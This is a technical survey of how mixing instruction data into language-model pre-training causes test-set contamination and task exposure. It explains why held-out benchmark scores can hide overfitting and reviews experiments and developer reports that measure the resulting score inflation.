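# Held-out evaluation when instruction data is mixed into pre-training: contamination, hidden overfitting and how to audit for them

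## How instruction data enters pre-training, and what "held out" means

Held-out evaluation means testing a machine-learning system on examples that its developers kept out of training. A system that has only memorized its training examples will do well on those and badly on new ones, so its score on new examples shows whether it has learned anything general. This kind of testing is harder with large language models because their developers now often mix instruction data (requests or questions followed by the desired answers) into the large body of text that a model first trains on. Some of that data resembles the tests that outsiders later run, and some comes from the same datasets. Since most developers do not publish the text, an outside evaluator often cannot tell which test questions, or even which kinds of question, are new to the model.

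### A question and its answer as training text

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this with the token that does come next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the right token becomes a little more probable. For a text made of tokens x₁ to x_T, training pushes down a quantity called the loss:

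L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token in light of the ones before it. Pre-training uses enormous amounts of text, such as the 20 trillion tokens that *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports for one recent NVIDIA model. It produces a base model, which can do little besides continue a text. Developers then tune the base model into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a further round of training on instruction data. This is why technical reports often label instruction data "SFT data" even when it is used in pre-training, which can be confusing.

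The formula above applies to any text at all, so instruction data needs no special machinery. Suppose a dataset of arithmetic problems stores each question next to its label, the correct answer. A developer fits the two into a template and gets a one-line document:

> Question: A crate holds 12 bottles. How many bottles do 5 crates hold? Answer: 60

The model trains on this line as it would on a line from a novel. Training makes "bottles" more probable after "12" and "60" more probable after "Answer:", because the loss has one term for each token, including the label.

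Fine-tuning often computes the loss on the response tokens only. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for the chat version of Index-1.9B, a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. In pre-training, the loss also includes the question tokens, so a model can learn the wording of a test question even from a page that leaves the answer out.

Instruction data can also look like ordinary text once it is in the corpus. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, tried keeping the special markers that separate speakers in chat data. The base model then produced those markers during tests, which disrupted the program that extracts its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The team dropped the markers and joined the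 messages with blank lines. A conversation in that form looks like a series of paragraphs, which makes it harder for an auditor to spot.

### Held-out items, held-out datasets, held-out tasks

"Held out" can mean three things, some much stronger than others. GSM8K has about 8,500 math word problems, split into a training part and a test part. A developer who trains on the training part and reports a score on the test part can claim held-out items, because the test problems weren't in the training data, although similar problems from the same dataset were. A developer who leaves out GSM8K but trains on other collections of math word problems can claim a held-out dataset. Only a developer who trains on no math word problems of any kind can claim a held-out task, and a good score then suggests that the model can solve a type of problem it wasn't trained on. A held-out task implies held-out datasets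 and items, but not the reverse.

The design for testing on held-out tasks goes back to T0, a model that Webson, Raffel and colleagues built to find out whether training on many tasks helps with new ones (*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, 2021). Flan, a concurrent project, investigated much the same question. The T0 team sorted 62 English datasets into 12 tasks and held out every dataset belonging to four of them: natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion, and word sense disambiguation.

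They used templates written by volunteers to turn each raw example from the remaining tasks into a plain-English request with its answer. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model, T0, on these requests and answers, then tested it on 11 datasets from the four held-out tasks. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on nine of them.

Drawing boundaries between tasks took some judgment. Webson and colleagues grouped datasets by format because grouping by skill did not work. "Commonsense" datasets, for example, range from grade-school science to American cultural norms. They also held out sentence completion, partly because it might be too similar to natural language inference. Drawing the boundaries differently will change which tasks count as seen in training.

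Whether a task counts as held out also depends on the exact list of training datasets. The same team trained a variant, T0++, on more datasets, including most of the SuperGLUE benchmark, which left only natural language inference and some tasks from the BIG-bench collection held out. A coreference score is therefore evidence of transfer to a new task for T0 but not for T0++. Webson and colleagues could tell which tasks were held out because they had chosen the fine-tuning data and checked the pre-training corpus for leaks.

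Even so, they doubted that web text was ever free of the tasks. Many websites list trivia questions with their answers, and a page like that trains a model to answer questions, even if nobody intended it to. They suspected that this accidental training explains much of what large models can do without tuning.

In zero-shot evaluation, the prompt contains only the request. In few-shot evaluation, a few solved examples come before the request, by convention five for MMLU (multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects) and eight for GSM8K. The model's parameters stay fixed either way. Both terms describe only the prompt, not the training history, so an inference test can still be called "zero-shot" when the model has trained on a million inference problems. The T0 evaluation followed a stricter standard, "true zero-shot", which also forbids using examples from the held-out tasks to pick the best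 version of the model or the best prompt.

### Why developers mix it in

The most obvious reason to mix instruction data into pre-training is that it improves test scores. A base model trained only on web text often fails a test because it gives the wrong form of answer, and practice with questions and answers helps with that. In a typical comparison from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, adding instruction data to a late-stage mix raised the score on a math development set from 28.5 to 46.0, while the general averages changed by a point or less.

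Developers also add instruction data to prepare the base model for post-training, the tuning that makes it an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and thinking traces (written-out reasoning that precedes an answer) for this reason. They found that the mix with this material did better on every group of base-model benchmarks even before post-training.

The other reason developers mix instruction data into pre-training is that it now costs less to produce. *Skywork* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the report on a 13-billion-parameter Chinese and English model, made this argument early. Labeled data used to be scarce because people had to write it by hand, so researchers pre-trained on unlabeled text to save their few labeled examples for fine-tuning. Developers can now use strong language models to generate large amounts of question-and-answer data at fairly low cost,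 which blurs the line between pre-training and fine-tuning. *Skywork* adds that good instruction data is a form of human knowledge, whoever or whatever wrote it, and that a base model may as well absorb it.

They also warn that a model that has practiced for the benchmarks may do well on those and no better than before on untested tasks, so its scores overstate its general ability and comparisons with other models become unfair. Both halves of the argument seem right, and they don't conflict. Someone who wants a model that solves math problems has no reason to object to practice with math problems. The problem arises when people use a benchmark score to judge abilities that the benchmark does not cover, as most readers do.

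The Skywork team partly addressed this worry by keeping exercises with solutions, from primary school to graduate level, out of the first three trillion tokens. They added the exercises in a second stage of about 130 billion tokens, where the exercises made up roughly a fifth of the text. This let the team measure the exercises' effect and gave users a version of the model trained without them.

### The decay phase

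Most developers who add instruction data put much of it near the end of pre-training. The reason involves the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment at each training step. Many recent runs use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls in the last part, the decay phase. Index-1.9B, for example, was trained on 2.8 trillion tokens. Its learning rate stayed at its peak until the final 400 billion, then fell to one percent of the peak.

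The loss drops quickly during the decay. Good data is limited, so developers save it for this stage, when they expect each token to have the most lasting effect. Li and colleagues tested this idea with four runs, two using warmup-stable-decay and two using a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate declines smoothly throughout. In one run of each pair, they raised the share of curated data over the last tenth of training. Warmup-stable-decay with the extra curated data performed best. With the cosine schedule, adding the curated data did slightly worse than leaving the mix unchanged, perhaps because the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new mix. Four small runs can't settle the question, but the results are consistent with what developers do.

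Another advantage of a short late stage, and one that matters more to an evaluator, is that repeating it takes little compute. Ettinger and colleagues tested candidate datasets for Olmo 3 in small runs, typically with five billion tokens of the candidate and five billion of web text, and compared benchmark scores afterward. For math alone, they considered 25 sources in 80 such runs and kept five. Developers thus often select late-stage data because it raised benchmark scores.

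Reports use different names for this part of training. "Annealing", "midtraining" and "phase two" all refer to roughly the same thing.

### What recent reports disclose

GLM-130B and Galactica already had instruction data in pre-training in 2022. The practice has since become more routine, at least among developers who describe their data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account, listing each data source for every phase of Soofi S, a model from a German consortium. The table compares its figures with those for Olmo 3, Index-1.9B and Skywork.

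| Model and stage | Instruction data | Similar data under other headings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, midtraining (100 billion tokens) | 6.1% | synthetic question-and-answer data, about 14%; thinking traces, about 8% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Soofi S, stable phase (about 20 trillion) | 3.5% | reasoning, 10.4% | Droste and colleagues |
| Soofi S, decay phase (about 6.6 trillion) | 8.5% | reasoning, 11.8% | Droste and colleagues |
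| Soofi S, long-context phase (about 0.1 trillion) | about 73% of the pool | | Droste and colleagues |
| Index-1.9B, decay phase of a controlled experiment | 7% | | Li and colleagues |
| Skywork-13B, second stage (about 130 billion) | about 20%, exercises with solutions | | Wei and colleagues |

Percentages can understate or overstate the amount of instruction data. Olmo 3's instruction data is about six billion tokens, or 0.1% of its training tokens, but it contains about 16 million separate documents, compared with 8,500 problems in GSM8K. A similar percentage in the decay phase of Soofi S amounts to more than 500 billion tokens.

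Instruction data can also be filed under other categories. Droste and colleagues put it at 8.5% of their decay-phase pool in one place, but elsewhere count an SFT mixture of about 930 billion tokens, which would be nearly 15%. The figures differ because the smaller one leaves out science questions in instruction format, which the report files under "reasoning". An evaluator who wants to know how much practice with questions a model has had should therefore count related categories as well as the one labeled instruction data.

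NVIDIA mixed instruction data into pre-training for three Nemotron 3 models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists synthetic SFT-style data (general, science and code) among fifteen categories of pre-training text. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* both keep the category, and Super adds datasets focused on reasoning. All three models switch to a mix chosen for quality late in training, with the switch coming earlier in each model, after 94% of training for Nano, 80% for Super and about 75% for Ultra.

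Hugging Face's SmolLM3 used relatively little instruction data in pre-training. Its developers added synthetic reasoning data in the final decay stage. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) rebuilt that stage from the public sources and found that the two sets of reasoning traces made up 0.55% of the tokens. The rebuild was possible only because the recipe was public.

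When a company publishes its instruction data, its choice of which benchmarks to imitate can also carry over into models built by others. NVIDIA released its pre-training SFT set, which includes questions in the style of MMLU. The developers of Soofi S trained on it, and *EngGPT2* (2026) explains that the developers of another open model did too.

All these figures come from developers who chose to publish them, and there is little reason to think they are typical. Li and colleagues remark that public reports rarely state whether pre-training included instruction data. They released two versions of their own model, one pre-trained with instruction data and one without, so that readers could compare them. Droste and colleagues complain that most releases include the model's weights and little more than a total token count. Qwen 3 32B, a strong Chinese model that Ettinger and colleagues compare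 with theirs, was released without a base model. The share of instruction data in the pre-training of such models could be zero or a quarter, and outsiders have no document to check.

### Test-set contamination and task exposure

Discussions of held-out scores often confuse two problems. Test-set contamination occurs when the training data includes test items, with or without their labels. Task exposure occurs when the model trains on data of the same kind as the test, but not on the test items themselves.

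NVIDIA's latest pre-training data is a fairly pure example of exposure. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used the training splits of many public benchmarks, but not the test splits, as seeds to generate new questions with the same structure, difficulty and answer format. If the procedure worked as described, the test items are still held out. The task is not, and the dataset is held out only in a technical sense, because the new questions were made to imitate it. The practice isn't improper, and NVIDIA describes it openly, but it means that a high score doesn't show how well the model handles an unfamiliar task.

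A model can be exposed to a benchmark to different degrees. Wei and colleagues use "in-domain data", a term they admit is vague, for both a benchmark's own training split and imitations that GPT-4 wrote from a few examples. Contamination seems closer to a yes-or-no matter, though paraphrases and translations of test items are borderline cases.

Developers who aim for exposure can also easily end up with contamination. The developers of Soofi S added a small dataset, about 0.05% of the decay-phase pool, that was supposed to contain paraphrased training splits of 25 standard benchmarks in English and German. One of these was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that has no training split. The whole test was published as a single file, and the site that hosts it labels such files "train" by default. The team's software relied on that label and included the test in the dataset.

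Outsiders found the mistake in the published dataset shortly after its release. Droste and colleagues then rechecked the rest and found the same error for three more benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. They withdrew their GPQA scores and published a full account of the error. If they had kept the dataset private, outsiders probably wouldn't have noticed.

Leaked test items and exposure to a question type need different remedies. A developer can delete leaked items, and an evaluator can write new ones, but neither step undoes exposure, because a model trained on a type of question keeps its advantage on new questions of that type.

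In a real corpus, memorization and legitimate practice are hard to distinguish. Flan, the collection from the project that ran alongside T0, now supplies 5% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix. Its makers built it by putting benchmark data into templates, and Ettinger and colleagues found benchmark material throughout it. They removed everything that matched any split of any benchmark they use, including more than 60,000 training examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension test. The model trained on the cleaned data scored substantially lower on DROP than a matched run on the uncleaned data. The team acknowledges that the lower score may mean that the model trained on uncleaned data had memorized answers, or only that the other model had lost a good deal of legitimate practice.

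## Why a held-out score no longer reveals overfitting

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. The usual check is to compare the model's score on its training examples with its score on held-out ones. For example, an image classifier that labels 98% of its training photographs correctly but only 70% of new ones has overfit. The check works only if the evaluator knows which examples are new to the model. Evaluators often don't know this when the training corpus is closed, meaning that outsiders can't read it.

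### What the ordinary check assumes

In learning theory, the true risk R is a model's expected error on a new example, and the empirical risk R̂ is its average error on the examples it trained on. The difference, R − R̂, is the generalization gap. Nobody can compute R exactly, so evaluators estimate it from a test set. The estimate is sound if the test items come from the distribution the evaluator cares about and had no influence on the model. The expected error on each item is then R, and the average error over many items comes close to R.

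Classical theory also assumes that training examples are independent draws from a single distribution. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language-model theory, that web text breaks this assumption because it mixes many sources of uneven quality. That makes theorems harder to prove, but a test on fresh items still works. The test becomes unreliable when its items may have influenced the model. If the whole test set was in the training data, the test score is a second training score, so the gap between training and test scores is close to zero, and a model that has memorized everything looks like one that generalizes perfectly.

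With a closed corpus, an outside evaluator can't compute a proper training score either. A benchmark's official training split is an unreliable substitute because the model could have trained on that split, the test split, both or neither. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) even claim that for language models "true hold-out has never been tried".

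### One score, several explanations

Suppose a model met some share c of the test items in training. Its score is then a weighted average:

observed score = (1 − c) × u + c × s

Here u is its score on the unseen items and s its score on the seen ones. Three imaginary models take the same test of 1,000 items:

| Model | Seen items | Score on seen items | Score on unseen items | Observed score | Expected score on new items |
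|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 90% | 60% | 66% | 60% |
| B | 500 | 72% | 60% | 66% | 60% |
| C | 0 | – | 66% | 66% | 66% |

Error bars don't help because they measure only the uncertainty from sampling test items. The standard error of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.5 points for all three models. The usual 95% interval runs from 63% to 69%, and for Models A and B it excludes the 60% the evaluator wants to measure. A bigger test with the same share of seen items would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

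The formula has three unknowns and the evaluator has only one equation, so the evaluator cannot recover u from the score alone. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had the answer key. Contamination can also distort rankings. A clean model with a true accuracy of 64% would rank below Models A and B, although it would beat both on new questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) treats confidence in a score as separate from the score itself, since the higher of two scores may deserve less confidence.

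Knowing something about c helps because s can't exceed 100%, so u must be at least (score − c)/(1 − c). For a score of 66%, u is at least 64% if the model saw no more than 5% of the items, which is good enough for most purposes. The minimum drops to 57.5% if the model saw 20% of them, and to 32% if it saw half. Benchmarks with that many seen items do exist, at least by the usual measures. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) searched the training corpus of Llama 1, a Meta model from 2023, for 13 benchmarks. For eight of them, the search flagged more than half of the items on average.

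Two further measurements would separate the three models. The first is a score on newly written items of the same kind, where A and B should drop to 60% and C should stay at 66%. With 1,000 new items, the 6-point drop is nearly three times its standard error, but with 200 it is only 1.6 times, which chance could easily produce. The second is a separate score on the seen items, which requires a list of them. It is needed to distinguish A from B, since both should score the same on the new items.

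Meta could draw up such a list for Llama 3 because it had the corpus. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its researchers counted an item as contaminated if enough of its tokens fell within eight-token sequences that also occur in the pre-training text. They then subtracted the score on the clean items from the score on the whole test and called the difference the estimated performance gain. In the notation above, this is c × (s − u). For HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, they flagged 85% of the items and estimated a gain of 14.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, which implies the model did about 17 points better on flagged items than on clean ones. For WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, they flagged 6% and found no gain. For MMLU, the method flagged too many items for them to usefully estimate the gain.

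Recall probably doesn't explain all of those 17 points. For each benchmark, Meta chose the matching threshold that gave the largest significant gain, and text that appears widely on the web may be easier to begin with. If Model A would have scored 75% on its 200 seen items without training on them, its score inflation would be 3 points, not 6.

Comparing seen with unseen items can also miss the effect of training. Spiesberger's team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3 on half of the story-based reasoning problems in MuSR, along with worked solutions. The model scored 66% before training. Afterward, it scored 87.9% on the half it had trained on and 87.3% on the other half. Meta's formula would put the gain at 0.3 points, although training had added more than 20.

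On True Detective, a related set of mystery puzzles, the score stayed at about 28%. That is a weak control, because the model started barely above guessing. Still, the model most likely learned how to solve MuSR problems, including ones it had not seen.

The result was different for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Training on exact copies of half the items raised the score on that half from 46.4% to 63.0%, but the score on the other half rose only to 48.8%. A gap between seen and unseen items is therefore good evidence of memorization, but the absence of a gap is only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized items.

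### Copies, paraphrases and practice

*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) defines three levels of overlap between training and test data. Exact contamination means the training data contains copies of test items, and semantic contamination means it contains paraphrases of them. Domain-level contamination means the training items come from the same distribution as the test, as when someone splits a benchmark at random and trains on one part. This third level is an extreme form of task exposure.

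They measured the effect of each by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on general instruction data, with or without some benchmark items included three times each. The table gives the scores without and with those items. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Overlap | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 28.7% → 97.6% | 45.1% → 89.2% |
| Paraphrases | 24.9% → 97.1% | 43.4% → 87.5% |
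| Other items from the same benchmark | 26.9% → 86.1% | 40.6% → 47.5% |

A model has overfit to exact copies of test items when it does well on those items without improving on others, as happened with MBPP. The term also applies, a little loosely, to paraphrases, because the model has still learned the answers to particular questions. It will do well on a reworded test too, so an evaluator who only rewords the items may not notice the overfitting.

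A model that trains on one sample of questions and does well on a fresh sample from the same source has generalized, by the textbook definition, so "overfitting" is the wrong word for how it handles that distribution. Its score is a fair estimate of how well it answers that benchmark's kind of question, but may be a poor measure of the broader skill the benchmark stands for. The Mistral model gained 59 points on TruthfulQA from training on other TruthfulQA questions, probably because it learned what the benchmark's right answers tend to look like rather than because it became that much more truthful. This shortcut helps less on MMLU, perhaps because knowing one fact about law or chemistry seldom helps with the next.

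Spiesberger's team calls this "shallow generalization", meaning gains that reach new items from a benchmark but not related benchmarks. Training on documents that only share the benchmark's topic apparently isn't enough to produce it. When the team fine-tuned on the documents in Olmo 3's tuning data that most resembled MuSR items, the MuSR score stayed between 65% and 69%. None of those documents were real duplicates.

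*ConStat* (2024), a statistical test for contamination, makes similar distinctions based on where a good score fails to generalize. Contamination is syntax-specific if the score falls on reworded items, sample-specific if it falls on new items from the same distribution, and benchmark-specific if it falls only on other benchmarks for the same skill. Only the first two are overfitting in the textbook sense.

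Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a developer may reasonably aim to train on every common task, but they ask developers who do so to say openly that they no longer keep training and test data separate.

### Training curves that look healthy

Developers watch for overfitting during training by comparing the loss on the training data with the loss on held-out validation text. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the model has begun to memorize. This works well for detecting memorization of the corpus as a whole, but test items are too small a part of the corpus to noticeably affect either loss. At 200 tokens each, all 8,500 problems in GSM8K would make up less than a ten-millionth of a 20-trillion-token run.

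Loss curves can look normal even when much more benchmark data has leaked into training. In a 2025 study of how to measure contamination, *DCR*, researchers deliberately trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K questions and answers mixed with ordinary web text. *DCR* reports that the training loss fell substantially while the loss on separate web text barely changed. The researchers used these curves to check that the leak had not damaged the model, but a developer who didn't know about the leak would also see no sign of a problem in them.

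A developer would notice crude forms of leakage because they damage a model's other skills. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, trained small models on benchmark data with no other text mixed in. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on only the practice questions that come with MMLU, its GSM8K score fell from 13.0% to 2.4%, and its score on CoQA, a reading test, fell from 25.9% to zero. In real pre-training, trillions of other tokens presumably prevent this damage.

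Tracking benchmark scores during training doesn't reveal overfitting either, because scores rise whether the model is learning or recalling test items. The timing of a rise doesn't help much. Scores often improve in the decay phase, which contains much of the instruction data, so a jump caused by leaked items would come when an improvement is already expected.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) uses the title phrase for cases in which a system is failing but its measurements look normal and no other signal reveals the failure. Bajaj lists benchmark contamination as one cause. The blindness is incidental if an available but unused measurement would reveal the failure, and structural if nothing computed from the available signals could. By these definitions, a developer who has the corpus but doesn't search it is incidentally blind, while an outsider who has only a score is structurally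 blind and needs new data.

### What a hold-out at the tuning stage certifies

Many studies hold tasks out of fine-tuning and then describe them as unseen, but the base model may already have been trained on those tasks during pre-training. T0's developers checked for this. Few later studies can, because their base models' pre-training data is not public.

A recent example is *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a University of Potsdam master's thesis on making models less sensitive to prompt wording. Sadrieh fine-tuned four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 "strictly unseen" ones, following T0's division of tasks. Sadrieh was careful at this stage, even removing a prompt template that turned HellaSwag, a test dataset, into topic classification, because topic classification was one of the training tasks. Since no test task appeared in the fine-tuning data, Sadrieh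 concludes that test performance reflects "task-level generalization rather than memorization".

The four models were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B. Sadrieh used the base versions, partly to limit the risk of contamination. This choice rules out exposure during post-training but not during pre-training.

There is some direct evidence on contamination for Llama 3.1 8B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the report Sadrieh cites for this model, has a table that includes two of the 11 test datasets, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. By Meta's count, most of HellaSwag was in the pre-training corpus in some form, while WinoGrande was mostly clean. The table has no entry for the other nine datasets.

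According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained the models on 36 trillion tokens and used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, question-answering, instructions and code. The report describes this generated data only by type, without naming any question datasets. Sadrieh noticed that Qwen3 8B followed the chat format correctly as a base model, whereas Llama 3.1 8B needed extra training to do so. One would expect this if Qwen3's pre-training data included many conversations.

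Flan, a widely used collection, could have exposed a base model to all of these tasks. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), a register of known overlaps, lists Flan as containing material from ANLI, HellaSwag, StoryCloze, WinoGrande and SuperGLUE. Those five benchmarks include all 11 of Sadrieh's test datasets, since three are rounds of ANLI and five belong to SuperGLUE. Outsiders don't know whether Meta or the Qwen team used Flan in pre-training.

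This is less of a problem for Sadrieh's main results because the thesis mostly compares training methods applied to the same base model, so any earlier exposure is common to all of them. Spiesberger and colleagues relied on the same reasoning when they used Qwen models whose data they couldn't inspect. But shared exposure can still distort a comparison. When Sadrieh evaluated Qwen3 8B by having it rank the possible answers, nearly every method scored within a fraction of a point of the others, so the results did little to distinguish them. A model that has memorized an answer might also give it however the prompt is worded, and so look robust. Sadrieh doesn't discuss pre-training exposure among the thesis's limitations.

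Even with an open corpus, test items labelled "unseen" may have appeared in the training data. Spiesberger's team also split ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, into a seen and an unseen half. They then discovered that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test, so the model had already been trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles at an earlier stage. The Olmo developers have since fixed the error. It is safer to name the stage, and to write "held out of fine-tuning" when only the fine-tuning data has been checked.

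### Measuring the benefit of tuning

Pre-training on instruction data also changes what a before-and-after comparison means. Researchers usually measure the benefit of instruction tuning as the tuned model's score minus the base model's. Suppose tuning takes a base model with no instruction data from 40% to 65%, a gain of 25 points. A similar model with instruction data in its pre-training might start at 58% and finish at 66%, a gain of 8 points. The second gain is smaller, even though the tuning method is no worse and the final model is slightly better, because the base model had already learned from instruction data.

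Newer models tend to gain less from fine-tuning, but a small gain doesn't identify the cause. In Sadrieh's experiments, training on many wordings of each prompt, shuffled together, beat training on a single wording by 4.1 points for Llama 3.2 1B and by 1.4 for Qwen3 8B. Sadrieh suspects that Qwen3 8B gained less because its output layer was left out of the training, but its larger size or earlier exposure could also explain the difference.

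The opposite error is to credit tuning with something the model learned in pre-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes experiments in which benchmark scores rose after reinforcement learning with random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they can't teach a model mathematics. According to the book, this should work only if the model has already trained on data very close to the benchmark, such as the same problems with different numbers. It calls this contamination a substantial confounder in many early studies that applied reinforcement learning to Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models. Researchers who add a run with random rewards can at least see how much of their gain doesn't depend on correct feedback.

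## How much instruction data raises scores without any test item

The most direct way to measure how much instruction data raises a score is to train the same model twice, once with the data and once without. Pre-training costs too much for most researchers to do this from the start, so they usually train both versions from a late checkpoint or a finished model. Several teams have run such experiments with questions and answers that resemble the tests but, as far as anyone knows, don't include the test items.

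### The Index experiment

Li and colleagues ran the best-controlled of these experiments, on Index-1.9B. They took one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the decay phase and trained it for 50,000 more steps in two separate runs. The first used only natural text, with a larger share of books, papers and encyclopedias. The second used the same mix plus 7% instruction data. At the model's usual batch size of four million tokens, each run would cover about 200 billion tokens, and the second would include roughly 14 billion tokens of instruction data.

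The table gives the results for this controlled pair and for the two finished models the team released, one without instruction data ("Pure") and one with it. C-Eval and CMMLU are Chinese counterparts of MMLU. ARC consists of school science questions, and HumanEval tests the ability to write short Python functions.

| Benchmark | Controlled pair, without → with | Change | Released models, without → with | Change |
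|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 → 51.21 | +7.46 | 46.24 → 52.53 | +6.29 |
| C-Eval | 43.61 → 52.41 | +8.80 | 46.53 → 57.01 | +10.48 |
| CMMLU | 42.35 → 49.79 | +7.44 | 45.19 → 52.79 | +7.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.75 → 59.57 | +16.82 | 41.97 → 65.15 | +23.18 |
| ARC-Easy | 61.61 → 78.86 | +17.25 | 61.10 → 81.35 | +20.25 |
| HellaSwag | 63.21 → 57.80 | −5.41 | 62.63 → 80.69 | +18.06 |
| GSM8K | 12.81 → 28.89 | +16.08 | 12.59 → 28.20 | +15.61 |
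| HumanEval | 12.20 → 18.29 | +6.09 | 12.2 → 18.9 | +6.7 |

In the controlled pair, seven of the eight scores rose, and the GSM8K score more than doubled. The HumanEval gain is the least certain of the seven because the test has only 164 problems and the gain is ten of them.

Li and colleagues say that an effect of this size could reorder public leaderboards, and their comparison with other models supports this. The released model without instruction data averages 50.61 over the first six tests in the table, about the same as Llama-2-7B. The one with instruction data averages 64.92, compared with 57.51 for Llama-2-13B, which is nearly seven times its size.

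Adding instruction data lowered the HellaSwag score by 5 points in the controlled pair, yet the released model with instruction data beat its counterpart by 18. Li and colleagues don't explain this, but their scoring method may be part of the reason. For HellaSwag and ARC, they scored the released models in two ways and reported the higher result. The cloze format measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation, without listing the options, while the other format uses the options' letters. Models that weren't trained on exam questions tend to do badly with letters, so taking the higher score probably helps the model with instruction data more. The released models also had a decay phase about twice as long as the controlled pair's, perhaps with different instruction data.

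The instruction data may have contained test items. The Index report describes how the team removed duplicate documents, but it mentions no search for benchmark questions and doesn't name the instruction datasets. Leaked items from one or two tests couldn't explain gains on seven, but a collection of benchmark data such as Flan might explain more of them. The gains are therefore an upper estimate of the effect of task exposure alone.

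### Other measurements of the rise

In an earlier experiment, Wei and colleagues on the Skywork team took a Skywork-13B checkpoint that had trained on 500 billion tokens and gave it just one billion tokens of exercises with solutions. Its C-Eval score rose from 28.3 to 50.8 and its GSM8K score from 6.9 to 40.7. C-Eval questions have four options, so the checkpoint had started barely above guessing. Afterward it beat the version trained on three trillion tokens of general text without the exercises. The team later compared the finished model's loss on real and imitation GSM8K questions and found no sign that it had trained on the GSM8K test.

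Zhou and colleagues continued training four models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, on the benchmarks' own training splits, which are as similar to the tests as data can be without containing test items. The table shows some of the results for the largest model, LLaMA-2-7B. RACE-M is a set of English reading exams, and C3 is a Chinese multiple-choice reading test.

| Added training data | MMLU | RACE-M | C3 | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
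|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 28.5 | 37.7 | 13.0 | 55.3 |
| MMLU's practice questions | 51.6 | 34.3 | 78.1 | 2.4 | 49.5 |
| Training splits of all the benchmarks | 52.2 | 61.9 | 78.3 | 23.9 | 61.1 |
| The same, with the prompts used in the tests | 56.0 | 58.8 | 78.6 | 30.2 | 61.2 |

The gains are large but less consistent for the smaller models. Phi-1.5, which had trained mostly on textbook-like material, improved on reading tests after training on all the training splits. Its GSM8K score fell from 28.5 to 14.9, even though those splits included GSM8K's own training problems.

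In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) compared how much a model gains from similar questions with how much it gains from the test questions themselves, which neither earlier experiment did. They used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, and split each dataset equally into training, test and spare examples. They continued the model's pre-training on either the spare or the test examples, mixed with some web text, and then fine-tuned it on the training examples. A baseline model received only the fine-tuning.

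On SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, the baseline gave exactly the right answer 41.8% of the time. Pre-training on the spare examples raised this to 52.4%, and pre-training on the test examples raised it to 53.4%. The one-point gap between them is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The two kinds of data also had nearly equal effects on three summarization datasets, where neither helped much. In these cases, replacing the test items in the training data with similar ones would have changed the score very little.

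The Children's Book Test, in which a model fills in a missing word after reading part of a story, was an exception. Scores were 19.4% for the baseline, 44.2% with spare examples and 52.1% with test examples. The spare examples still produced about three-quarters of the gain from test examples. Larger models memorize more readily, as Palavalli and colleagues point out, so the advantage of test items over similar questions might be bigger in a current model.

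Gains of this size also appear in newer models. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), a paper about a change to model architecture, took the open model Marin-8B from just before its decay phase and trained it on about ten billion tokens selected to build particular abilities. Scores rose from 19.0 to 47.0 on GSM8K, from 5.3 to 19.1 on MATH (competition problems), and by 8.9 points on MMLU. The architecture change added 3.2 points on GSM8K. The rest of the gain isn't all due to the choice of data, since scores in the Index experiment rose sharply in the decay phase even without instruction data.

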